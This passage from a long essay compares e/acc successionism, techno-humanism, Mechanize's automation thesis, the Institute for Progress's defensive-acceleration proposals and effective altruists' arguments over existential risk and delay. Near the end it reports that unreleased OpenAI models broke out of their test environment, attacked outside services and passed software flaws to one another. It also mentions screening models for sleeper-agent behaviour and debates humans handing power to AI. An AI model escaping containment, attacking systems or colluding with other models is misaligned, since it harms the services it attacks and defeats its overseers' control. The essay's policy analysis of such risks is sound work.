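The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon and some others in e/acc call themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and they expect people to look back on attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. People often call the wish for AI to inherit the world "successionism".

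Some of the disagreement is about words. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says he would be happy to exist as an upload (a copy of his mind running on a computer), which Verdon would count as post-human. He also rejects the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness. According to the notes, consciousness does have value, but there is no need to worry about unconscious machines taking over because evolution will favour conscious ones. This is a guess, and if an unconscious machine could do the same work for less energy, the founders' own theory seems to predict that evolution would favour it instead.

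Many people who use the e/acc label probably don't believe any of this. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argued that e/acc, taken seriously, means hastening the "replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". But it said that followers often didn't take human-level AI seriously and used the label to show that they supported the technology industry and disliked the "safety-police". In May 2026, RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* described e/acc as having gained ground among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, with a policy of deregulating AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. That description doesn't mention succession. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay on Land, similarly contrasts "tech bros" who see accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon with the "much darker" thing that Land glimpsed.

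Critics on the other side see the pressure to accelerate as the real danger. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that e/acc offers people a choice between accelerating and dying, which puts human dignity below a technological command that nobody may question.

### What the progress movement values instead

Crawford's name for his own philosophy is "techno-humanism". Crawford (2024), in *On “techno-humanism”*, explained that he wanted a term that covered both the value of technology and human well-being as its ultimate goal. He compares with the e/acc founders as follows:

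| Question | E/acc's founders | Crawford |
|---|---|---|
| What is progress for? | The growth of intelligence and civilisation, in whatever form | Human well-being |
| Does it happen by itself? | Physics and competition favour it, and people can speed it up | No, most inventive periods died out |
| Is AI dangerous? | Competition will favour higher forms of intelligence, so alarm is misplaced | Yes, and people should find and fix the dangers |
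| What is government for? | Leaving markets free to experiment | Removing obstacles to building, and preparing for disasters |

The first row matters most. Crawford's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* holds that science, technology and industry are good "not in themselves" but because they help people flourish. A machine civilisation that used the energy of a whole galaxy would therefore be a failure if it had no people in it. *Chapter 3, Ode to Man* adds that techno-humanists love humanity and revere what it has made. In his exchange with Collier, Crawford went further and based the values people share, such as life, health and happiness, on "our nature as a particular kind of biological entity". That directly contradicts the e/acc notes, though he was explaining why he isn't a utilitarian, not discussing e/acc.

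Crawford acknowledges that not everyone in the progress movement shares his moral theory. But he told Riskgaming that people in the movement are all humanists at some level and also believe in agency, meaning that how the future goes is partly up to us.

Both camps describe themselves as optimists, which obscures the differences in the second and third rows of the table. Crawford criticized complacent optimists before ChatGPT was released, writing in a 2021 magazine article, which he quotes on his blog The Roots of Progress, that optimists "can be too quick to dismiss or downplay the problems of technology". A complacent optimist expects things to turn out well, while an active one expects that people can make them turn out well if they do the work. The e/acc founders are active about building technology but complacent about its consequences, because they have "faith" (their word) that adaptation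 will take care of the outcome.

Others reached a similar position separately. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, a reply to Andreessen, agrees that optimism about technology was right for almost all of history, but argues that technology's power has made the simple version of that optimism outdated. It calls for people to study how technology can serve their values as well as how to build it.

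### Mechanize and the claim that automation is inevitable

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the San Francisco start-up Mechanize, are harder to place. All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they said they would build simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn to do whole jobs by practising. They put the market at all the wages in the world, about $60 trillion a year, of which American workers earn about $18 trillion.

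The launch caused a row. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, Fortune reported. But Patrick Collison, who co-founded progress studies, has invested in the company, according to Outsource Accelerator.

The three founders explained their reasoning that October in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream that people can dam for a while but can't stop from reaching the valley floor.

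They argue first that people discover technologies in an order nobody chose. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, on different continents, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. The computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

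The founders then address the counterexamples. They argue that Americans could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons because those have no substitute. They admit that human cloning is a real exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

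AI that can replace workers would quickly give its users an advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The founders conclude that firms and countries that automate fully will outcompete those that keep humans involved. They think this outcome is inevitable, and they want to hasten it because they expect it to bring cures and abundance.

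### Objections to the claim

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied section by section. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that the people of ancient Mexico knew about the wheel and used it on toys, but never for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

His better example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors funded renewables for decades until they could compete on price. People can therefore sometimes create a substitute where none exists. Drago wants AI developers to do the same by building tools that keep human workers competitive. The comparison is imperfect, because a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel is as useful as one from coal, but it isn't clear that a person working with an AI will stay as productive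 as an AI working alone.

Drago also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if people decline to develop something, Mechanize can say that it offered no decisive advantage. A month later, Mechanize's founders made the same accusation against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book makes no testable predictions about present systems, and that developers will be able to correct AI step by step as it becomes more powerful.

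Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the founders leave out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. Others in the same discussion gave examples of restraint that worked for a long time. China kept the secret of silk from the West for centuries, even though anyone who stole it could have made a fortune. The number of nuclear weapons has fallen far since the Cold War, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

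The most damaging reply is that even if the technology is inevitable, how it arrives still matters. One commenter compared it to a car going at 60 miles an hour, which will stop whether the driver brakes or hits a wall, but the difference matters a great deal to the passengers. The founders allow that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and they can hardly deny it, since they started a company to change the timing. Delay and regulation are a lot of what people who worry about AI are asking for, and someone who thinks the technology is inevitable can still want another twenty years to prepare for it.

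### Would the handover be good?

The founders spend most of their October essay on whether full automation will happen and only a few lines on why it would be good. Even *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technological determinist, complains that they give no evidence or argument that it would be good.

In 2023, Barnett described a future in which humans gradually hand over power to AI systems, whose values then drift until the systems stop listening to humans, and he called it "very bad". In his reply to Kulveit, he says he worded that poorly. He objects to AI systems seizing power by force, which he thinks is unlikely. If humans hand over power willingly, through law and trade, he thinks the result will probably be good or at least morally neutral. He expects people to live well on dividends, welfare, charity, help from family and a few jobs where customers prefer a human.

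Other commenters doubted this because people who live on welfare have less bargaining power than people whose work somebody needs. One argued that ordinary people have been treated decently only since rulers needed them as soldiers, and that AI weapons would end that need. Kulveit partly disagreed because armies could already put down far more unrest than they do, and he thinks money and culture hold them back.

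Barnett also argues that even if a pause reduced the risk of a violent takeover, the billions of lives that faster medical progress could save would justify going ahead. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, and the total would reach two billion only after a delay of more than thirty years. His figure therefore supports the case against a pause of decades but is far too large for a pause of a year or two. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.7 percentage points.

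Mechanize's founders therefore share e/acc's belief that the outcome is fixed, and Barnett shares its calm about humans losing control. But like Crawford, they defend automation by how it would benefit people, and they don't appeal to the will of the universe. Their style has been successful in Silicon Valley. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, reports the guest's view that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, while promising to replace all human labour wins admiration.

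### Is the difference only one of tone?

Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. A critic could say the same of the progress movement, and claim that Crawford wants what Andreessen wants but argues for it more politely.

His policies give this some support. Crawford and a typical e/acc supporter would oppose similar rules, such as licences for chips or training runs, or mandatory agency approval of new models. But Crawford also wants the testing, monitoring and defences he proposed in 2024, and he accepts some narrow or temporary bans on research. The e/acc notes propose no safeguard except competition.

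Outsiders disagree about how to classify Crawford. The Stanford Review's *Techno-Optimism with Seat Belts* lists him among "decelerationist thinkers" who have doubts about Andreessen's manifesto. But Harvard's Berkman Klein Center invited him to a debate on 5 November 2025 between what it called accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. The center's *AI Triad* lists the other speakers as Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which left Crawford as the natural accelerationist.

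The three didn't divide as neatly as their labels suggest. According to Alma Mater's *AI Triad*, a student-run report of the event, Crawford speculated that AI could sustain economic growth of 20% a year, enough to double an economy in under four years, and said it could be very good if people managed it well. McGrail agreed with much of this. He thought even a 10% chance of catastrophe called for precautions. He wanted more openness from AI companies, outside audits and tests before release, but no heavy-handed regulation yet. These proposals are much closer to Crawford's list than anything in e/acc, although McGrail wanted federal law to require some of them.

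Kak disagreed most sharply with the other two. She objected that calling AI "transformational" takes too much for granted, and argued that a few giant companies have set its course and are gathering power as a result. McGrail agreed with her about the companies' power. She also suggested that the organisers find more optimistic names for the camps, because she thought it took "audacious hope" to believe that AI could develop along another path.

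## Progress advocates who want to steer AI and build defences

Some people in the progress movement have a hope similar to Kak's, that AI could take another path. The movement's safety-minded wing, strongest at the Institute for Progress (IFP), thinks progress is good but the order of inventions matters. Its members think markets spend too little on protective inventions, and they want to speed these up so that they arrive before the dangers they guard against.

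### Why the order matters

Nick Bostrom named this strategy "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risk. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence its timing. So he wanted to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the weapons.

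In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous in itself, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how an AI model works internally, would be a safety technology, while a vaccine is a defensive one. Their third category was substitutes, which provide the same benefit at less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

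IFP's August 2025 essay *Preparing for Launch* applies this reasoning to AI. The same AI skills can help someone design a virus or detect one, and break into a computer or fix the vulnerability first. The amount of harm may depend on which use people develop first. AI advances fastest where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, so a government can speed up a useful application, for instance by releasing scientific data that its agencies have never published.

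The essay criticises the original idea for concentrating on new risks and neglecting the benefits of going faster. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. Markets neglect many of these technologies, much as they neglect defences, because there is little money in them. IFP wants to accelerate both the medical technologies and the defences.

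IFP's best precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than usual. But Warp Speed began when the virus was already killing people and everyone knew what they needed, whereas anyone preparing for advanced AI has to choose the target before the emergency.

### Clean air and safer code

To apply the idea, someone has to name a threat, find a technology that would protect people from it, work out why the market isn't supplying that technology, and then pay for it.

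Far-UVC lamps are one defence against an engineered virus that spreads through the air. They emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which inactivates airborne viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates human skin. Because the light works even on a virus that nobody has seen before, lamps in schools, offices and trains could slow an epidemic before scientists had a vaccine. But a restaurant owner who installs them pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the customers would otherwise have infected later.

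*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), IFP's main statement on AI that year, proposes that the federal government pay for large trials of air-cleaning technologies such as far-UVC and recommend updates to the building standard for airborne infection. It also proposes that Congress give building owners incentives to buy the equipment.

The lamps would take years to install, and IFP expects the worst pandemics to move faster. So it also wants to make dangerous viruses harder to build by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. A company that screens voluntarily bears a cost that its rivals avoid. Congress was considering such a requirement in August 2026 as part of a biotechnology bill. IFP accepts this restriction on technology in biology because attacks there are cheaper and quicker than defences.

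It is unclear how much AI adds to this threat. IFP concedes that, as of mid-2025, AI had no significant measured effect on whether novices could make biological weapons, though models have improved since. But far-UVC would also help against flu, so money spent on it wouldn't be wasted if no attack came.

IFP's main example for AI is software. Its 2025 paper *The Great Refactor* starts from the danger that attackers will use AI to find flaws in old code. About 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs are mistakes in handling memory, which let an attacker crash the system or insert malicious code. Rust, a newer language, checks memory use before the program runs and rejects most of these mistakes. AI can now do much of the translation from C and C++ into Rust.

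Thousands of companies depend on open-source code that a few volunteers maintain, and none of those companies has much reason to pay for rewriting it. IFP proposes a nonprofit, funded with $100 million over five years, to rewrite 100 million lines of the most important code before 2030.

That comes to a dollar a line. Wallach (2026), in a keynote at a computer security conference, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. So the proposal relies on AI making the work about a thousand times cheaper. IFP budgets for tens of specialists to check the results, and says their time is already a bigger constraint than the translation.

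IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each incident costs $4.8 million. The total also implies roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines. If attackers exploited only 0.05%, the savings would fall to about $380 million, still nearly four times the budget. Whether anyone would use the new code is less certain. IFP admits that operators of critical infrastructure often run outdated software, and that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking employees.

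### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, as an alternative both to e/acc and to putting AI under central control. He said, as Unchained reported, that the "d" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". His update, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), again calls for accelerating technologies that help people defend themselves rather than cause harm. He also favours technologies that spread power rather than let a small elite decide for everyone.

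The second condition rules out some effective defences. A worldwide camera network might catch a terrorist building a virus, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Bostrom had suggested that a sufficiently dangerous world might need surveillance of that kind. Buterin prefers open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and stronger computer security, which protect people without requiring them to trust a protector. He also likes Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so no central censor has to decide what is true.

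Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator he co-founded, had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

By 2025 Buterin thought that building defences might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. According to Coinlive, he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does and, if that proved too weak, building a worldwide "soft pause" into industrial-scale AI hardware. The chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, and withholding it could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

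The soft pause is in some tension with Buterin's preference for decentralisation, since a few bodies could switch off most of the world's AI. His design limits abuse of this power by making the authorisation all or nothing, so nobody could stop a rival's chips and keep their own running. The pause would still be a bigger intervention than the chip licences Crawford rejected.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that d/acc depends on people continuing to build only the approved kinds of technology and to admire others who do. It argues that such a culture probably would not last until 2200, because incentives usually shape culture. This is a problem for d/acc as a permanent way of running the world, but it matters less for particular projects such as air-cleaning lamps, which work regardless of what their owners believe.

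### What the Institute for Progress has proposed

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* collects proposals for projects that IFP thinks markets won't deliver soon enough. Of the original 16 proposals from 2025, nine are about science and seven are about security. The security proposals include detecting new pathogens by sequencing genetic material, using AI to patch critical software, protecting AI models from foreign spies, and checking models for hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour.

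The science proposals got further in the first few months, according to IFP's January 2026 call for new ideas. IFP reported that a proposal for independent research organisations had inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bipartisan bill, that a philanthropic fund was going to buy technical documents from drug companies, and that someone was drafting a bill on automatic replication of scientific studies. *The Great Refactor* produced the clearest result on security, a much smaller one: a set of grants for its author to explore starting the nonprofit.

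Money may no longer be the main obstacle. IFP noted in the same call that OpenAI's foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and that donors and officials were asking it where such money should go. Some of IFP's security proposals are cheap by comparison:

| Proposal | Purpose | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Refactor | Rewrite vulnerable open-source code | $100 million over five years | Grants to explore a nonprofit |
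| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Let the government test and track advanced AI | $84 million a year | Had about $15 million; the administration requested $27 million for 2027 |
| Pathogen early-warning system | Sequence samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics | $80 million a year | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Secure data centre | Keep spies from stealing advanced models | $37–50 million for a prototype | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

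IFP calculated in May 2026 that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on the testing centre to give it the same share of the government budget as Britain gives its equivalent. The centre is useful to people who disagree about AI risk, since its tests could show that a danger is smaller than feared.

Since 2024 IFP has published plans for quickly building giant AI data centres in the United States, and it opposes the moratoria that several states and senators have proposed. It wants communities to volunteer for special industrial zones, where developers would get faster permits in return for legally guaranteed local benefits.

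The other aim is to keep advanced chips out of China, and IFP's results there have been mixed. In April 2025 IFP urged the US government to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip immediately. The government restricted them that month but reversed course in the summer. In November it decided not to allow exports of a version of the more powerful Blackwell chip, which IFP had also examined. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) then analysed sales of the H200. Shortly after it was published, a news outlet reported that the government would allow those sales. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from IAPS, another think tank, estimates that the resulting limit permits about 900,000 chips, equal to roughly two years of Chinese production.

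Judging by IFP's own figures, chip controls seem to gain only a little time. In August 2026 IFP put America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one and its lead in AI at about eight months. Raising the advantage to more than a hundred to one would add "several months" to that lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models might add about seven more. IFP's best case, with every measure working, is a lead of over two years.

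### Pacing

IFP wants American companies to be able to use that lead to manage risks. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI systems. Fist and colleagues responded in August with 23 recommendations and a definition of pacing that is much narrower than a general slowdown.

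Under their definition of pacing, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as putting existing AI to wider use or researching how to make further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies pacing yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version published on Noahpinion, IFP's researchers say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

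For now, they want preparation. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. A consortium of government and industry would develop ways to check how a data centre is using its chips, for example by measuring its power consumption or rerunning a small sample of its work. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Without such tools, IFP warns, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because the only ways to enforce an agreement would be large inspections or data centre shutdowns.

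Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favoured the recommendations. He wrote in *Import AI 468* that they would give countries more options (Clark, 2026). He was easy to persuade, because he had already said publicly that he would support managing the pace of AI.

IFP's August report repeats Crawford's view that safety is a core part of progress. But IFP also wants the government to keep a register of AI chips and Congress to require chips to verify their location, whereas Crawford rejected a global tracking system as frighteningly intrusive. IFP replies that the location checks need not reveal much about what the chips are doing. A bigger problem with the plan is that AI companies could use America's longer lead and the extra data centres to race ahead, and the thresholds would be guidelines that nobody has promised to follow.

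### Objections

Crawford doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will be protective. IFP offers some good evidence for his view. The chips that train today's AI descend from video game hardware, but a funder who wanted to influence AI in 2005 would probably not have thought of regulating computer games. Google's work on search led to the transformer, the design behind nearly all advanced models.

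IFP responds by proposing forecasts over shorter periods. Companies and governments can test the newest models for dangerous abilities and use the time before those abilities become widely available to prepare. IFP estimates the delay at around eight months for Chinese and openly released models, which is long enough to stockpile masks but much too short to fit a country's buildings with lamps. Some technologies are also easier to judge than others. Better air filters have no obvious use in an attack, while an AI that finds software flaws is clearly useful to both attackers and defenders.

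Another objection is that safety work often makes AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. In January, IFP called for training environments that would teach AI to prove complex software correct, and a model trained in them might well get better at programming in general.

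Supporters can answer that a project should be judged only by what it changes compared with what would have happened without it. AI companies are already spending heavily on their models' programming ability, so a small defensive project barely speeds them up, while the code it secures might otherwise have stayed insecure for years. This argument is convincing for software hardening but less so for alignment research, because customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask.

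Defence may also be too slow. Formal models in which spending on safety lowers risk assume that the spending works in time. IFP estimates that AI's cyberattack abilities double about every five months, and hospitals and power companies can take longer than that to install an update. For software, IFP proposes giving defenders the best AI first, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. For biology, it also relies on restrictions, so differential development isn't a complete alternative to controlling dangerous technology.

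These defences can also help when the attacker is an AI system. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to IFP, OpenAI's models had also been finding flaws in shared software libraries during training and testing, and passing them to one another. Safer libraries would have given the models fewer flaws to share, but a more capable system might find flaws that the engineers had missed.

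## The dispute with effective altruism over existential risk

Effective altruists and progress advocates have argued about existential risk since at least 2021, and AI has become the main subject of the argument. Both groups want far-UVC lamps, DNA screening and safer software, and they share donors such as Open Philanthropy. Both movements developed among Californian technologists and economists who like long, detailed blog posts.

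### The exchanges of 2021

That May, Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the two movements in an EA Forum post, *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021). He focused on effective altruists who accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In his view, they mostly agreed with the progress movement about the past, since both consider the Industrial Revolution an enormous gain that people underrate. But he thought these effective altruists would also count the hydrogen bomb as a turning point, because it gave humanity the means to destroy itself. They worry more that people will mismanage progress than that it will stop. Crawford called this a good account.

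In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" stands for existential risk), Crawford (2021) then asked effective altruists where the two movements fundamentally disagreed. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. In his analogy, effective altruists think the car is out of control and want to steer it better before anyone accelerates. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down, and that steering matters but is less important than speeding up. Some other passengers are shouting to turn round, and a few are sabotaging the car. Crawford asked whether effective altruists would accept any sacrifice, however large, for a slightly lower risk, and whether they assumed new technology was bad until shown otherwise.

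One commenter replied that the importance of speed depends on the kind of journey. On a road trip with limited holiday time, driving slowly means seeing less. A family moving permanently to a better country can take its time, since it would lose almost nothing by arriving a little late but would lose everything in a crash.

Another commenter said that hardly anyone wanted to stop progress, and that the question was where an extra dollar would do the most good. The world already spent about 2% of its GDP on research and development. Spending 0.1% on existential risk, about as much as people spend on ice cream, would have meant increasing the 2021 budget roughly a thousandfold. World GDP was then about $100 trillion, so the estimate implies a budget of about $100 million a year. Such a small budget is a good reason for a donor to choose safety over growth, but the commenter acknowledged that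 this reason weakens as more money arrives. By 2026 OpenAI's foundation alone had committed $25 billion to medicine and resilience to AI.

### The value of a delay

Many effective altruists take their view of speed and safety from *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper in which Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If the supercluster held only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

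This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. The break-even point is roughly:

longest acceptable delay = reduction in extinction risk × length of the future

If the future would last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying technological progress by ten million years, which is about the figure Bostrom gives.

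Crawford asked whether a reduction of 0.001% would then be worth a wait of 10,000 years. By this formula it would. One commenter accepted the trade in the abstract but not in practice, because almost anyone asking for a billion dollars could make a case for a 0.001% chance of success. Another refused to wait ten million years for such a small reduction, since everyone now alive would die first.

Like Cowen's case for growth, this result depends on how long civilisation will last. If it had only about 700 years left, as Cowen once half-jokingly estimated, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only seven years.

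Crawford objected that progress advocates want a higher growth rate, which is worth much more than a head start of a few years. Daniel agreed that this would be true if the future were short. Over 500 years, growth of 3% instead of 2% makes the world roughly a hundred times richer. But growth cannot continue at such rates for long. After ten thousand years at the current rate, the economy would be 10²⁰⁰ times its present size, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. In a very long future, a higher rate therefore mostly means reaching the limit of growth sooner.

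Crawford did not trust anyone's ability to extrapolate so far. He suggested that if effective altruists won't discount the distant future on moral grounds, they should apply an "epistemic discount" for their ignorance of it. Daniel had some sympathy with this, but he thought that if physics turned out so different from what we believe, he would be wrong about many other things too and would have no particular reason to favour growth. He also thought the risk of extinction this century was high enough to deserve priority even for someone who looked only a few hundred years ahead.

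### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on giving full weight to people who don't exist yet. In the discussion under Daniel's post, Crawford wrote that he was more interested in actual lives than potential ones, and that he would probably care more about the distant future if medicine could cure ageing. In a comment collected in *All of jasoncrawford's Comments + Replies*, he doubts that thought experiments about population size help in judging progress. He thinks immigration, for example, is good because it gives people the freedom to improve their lives.

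In a 2003 paper, Bostrom considered the view of someone who cares mainly about existing people. Such a person has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that these people will die of old age before technology can prevent it, so speed becomes much more important. Crawford said he found this part of the paper more sympathetic and wondered whether it was the crux of the dispute.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom worked out the numbers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky heart surgery. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone, it still lengthens the average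 life when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to about 33%.

At 97%, the gamble offers a 3% chance of a very long life and almost certain death now, which is worse than the average suggests. Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and he finds that high risks are still often worth taking. The 97% also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research continues, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it.

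Crawford seems to have identified at least part of the crux of the dispute. Even if two people agreed on every fact about AI, one who gives future generations full weight could accept a delay of millions of years, while one who counts only the living would usually accept a few years. But to decide how long a delay to accept, the second person still needs to know how dangerous AI is and how much safer a delay would make it.

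### Whether anyone can reduce the risk

Crawford also doubted that anyone could do much about these risks. He thought some arguments about extinction resembled "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems to justify paying. He meant that any one project could change the risk of extinction only by a minuscule amount, not that the risk itself was minuscule.

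Several people replied that in most large efforts, one person is very unlikely to change the outcome. One campaign worker almost certainly won't decide a referendum on science funding, but the campaign may still win. Progress advocates also rely on tiny improvements, which they expect to compound over centuries. One commenter guessed that AI safety researchers as a whole could reduce existential risk by about three percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save 240 million lives on average, without counting future generations. If that guess is anywhere near right, it answers the charge of Pascal's mugging.

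Crawford told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that raising annual GDP growth by a percentage point or two was much more obviously possible than preventing an AI catastrophe, because economists have history, data and the chance to try again. Shah answered that economists can't run experiments on the world economy either, while AI researchers can try a safety method on existing systems and see the results within hours or weeks. He found it plausible that safety researchers were ten times more likely to be working on entirely the wrong things, but not a thousand times.

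Shah's case has become stronger since then. In 2021, Crawford wondered how anyone could make something safe when nobody had quite invented it yet. Researchers now have very capable systems to study, including some that have broken out of their test environments.

Some progress advocates reply that stagnation could also end in catastrophe. The investor Peter Thiel told one of the first effective altruism conferences that a rich world that kept stagnating was on a one-way path to apocalypse. Crawford thought failing to sustain progress would be a global catastrophe, if not an existential one. One respondent to his post agreed that stagnation lasting centuries was a serious risk, especially with population growth slowing, but considered it much less likely than other existential risks. If AI relieves the shortage of researchers, growth should speed up again. On that view, someone who fears stagnation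 has a good reason to want AI eventually, though not necessarily as soon as possible.

### The dialogue of 2024

Three years later, Collier and Crawford returned to the argument in Asterisk, focusing more on how each movement reasons. Crawford said effective altruists trust a model even when it contradicts intuition. He joked that they fund a project because they calculate in a spreadsheet that it is worth 10,483.5 QALYs (years of healthy life), while progress funders look for brilliant people with crazy ideas.

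Collier said she often argues against relying on the models, which leave things out, but that building one makes her check her assumptions. She also thinks effective altruists are more conscious of what their money could do elsewhere. She estimated that the best global health charities save about one life for every $3,000, so a $3 million grant diverted from them to a crazy idea has to do more good than saving a thousand people.

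They disagreed most sharply about P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Crawford said that people in the progress movement tend to invoke Knightian uncertainty and refuse to give a figure. Collier also criticizes P(doom), because one person may mean extinction and another a future in which AI keeps humans on Earth as if in a nature reserve, and because a precise number can look more rigorous than it is. But she thought it was a very strong claim that nobody can know anything about the risk, since most of the arguments concern existing technology and how it might develop over a few decades. In her view, anyone who rules out estimates must also think AI progress itself is unpredictable.

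Crawford's best evidence was Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risk. Collier had mentioned that Bostrom thought at the time that people might need to build human-level AI sooner to protect themselves against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as an example of how hard it is to foresee the details that matter. It's a fair point against detailed plans for steering technology, though Bostrom was right that AI would matter a great deal.

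Crawford also accused effective altruists of being technocrats who think educated elites should run the world. He complained that they blame opposition to technology on failures of "coordination", an explanation he thought didn't fit cases like the crowd that burned a Waymo car in San Francisco. Collier replied that effective altruists have no agreed set of policies, and that much of their practical work is building things, such as wastewater monitoring and germicidal lamps. The charge of technocracy also applies to parts of the progress movement, since the Institute for Progress employs experts in Washington to advise the government on what to fund and which chips to track.

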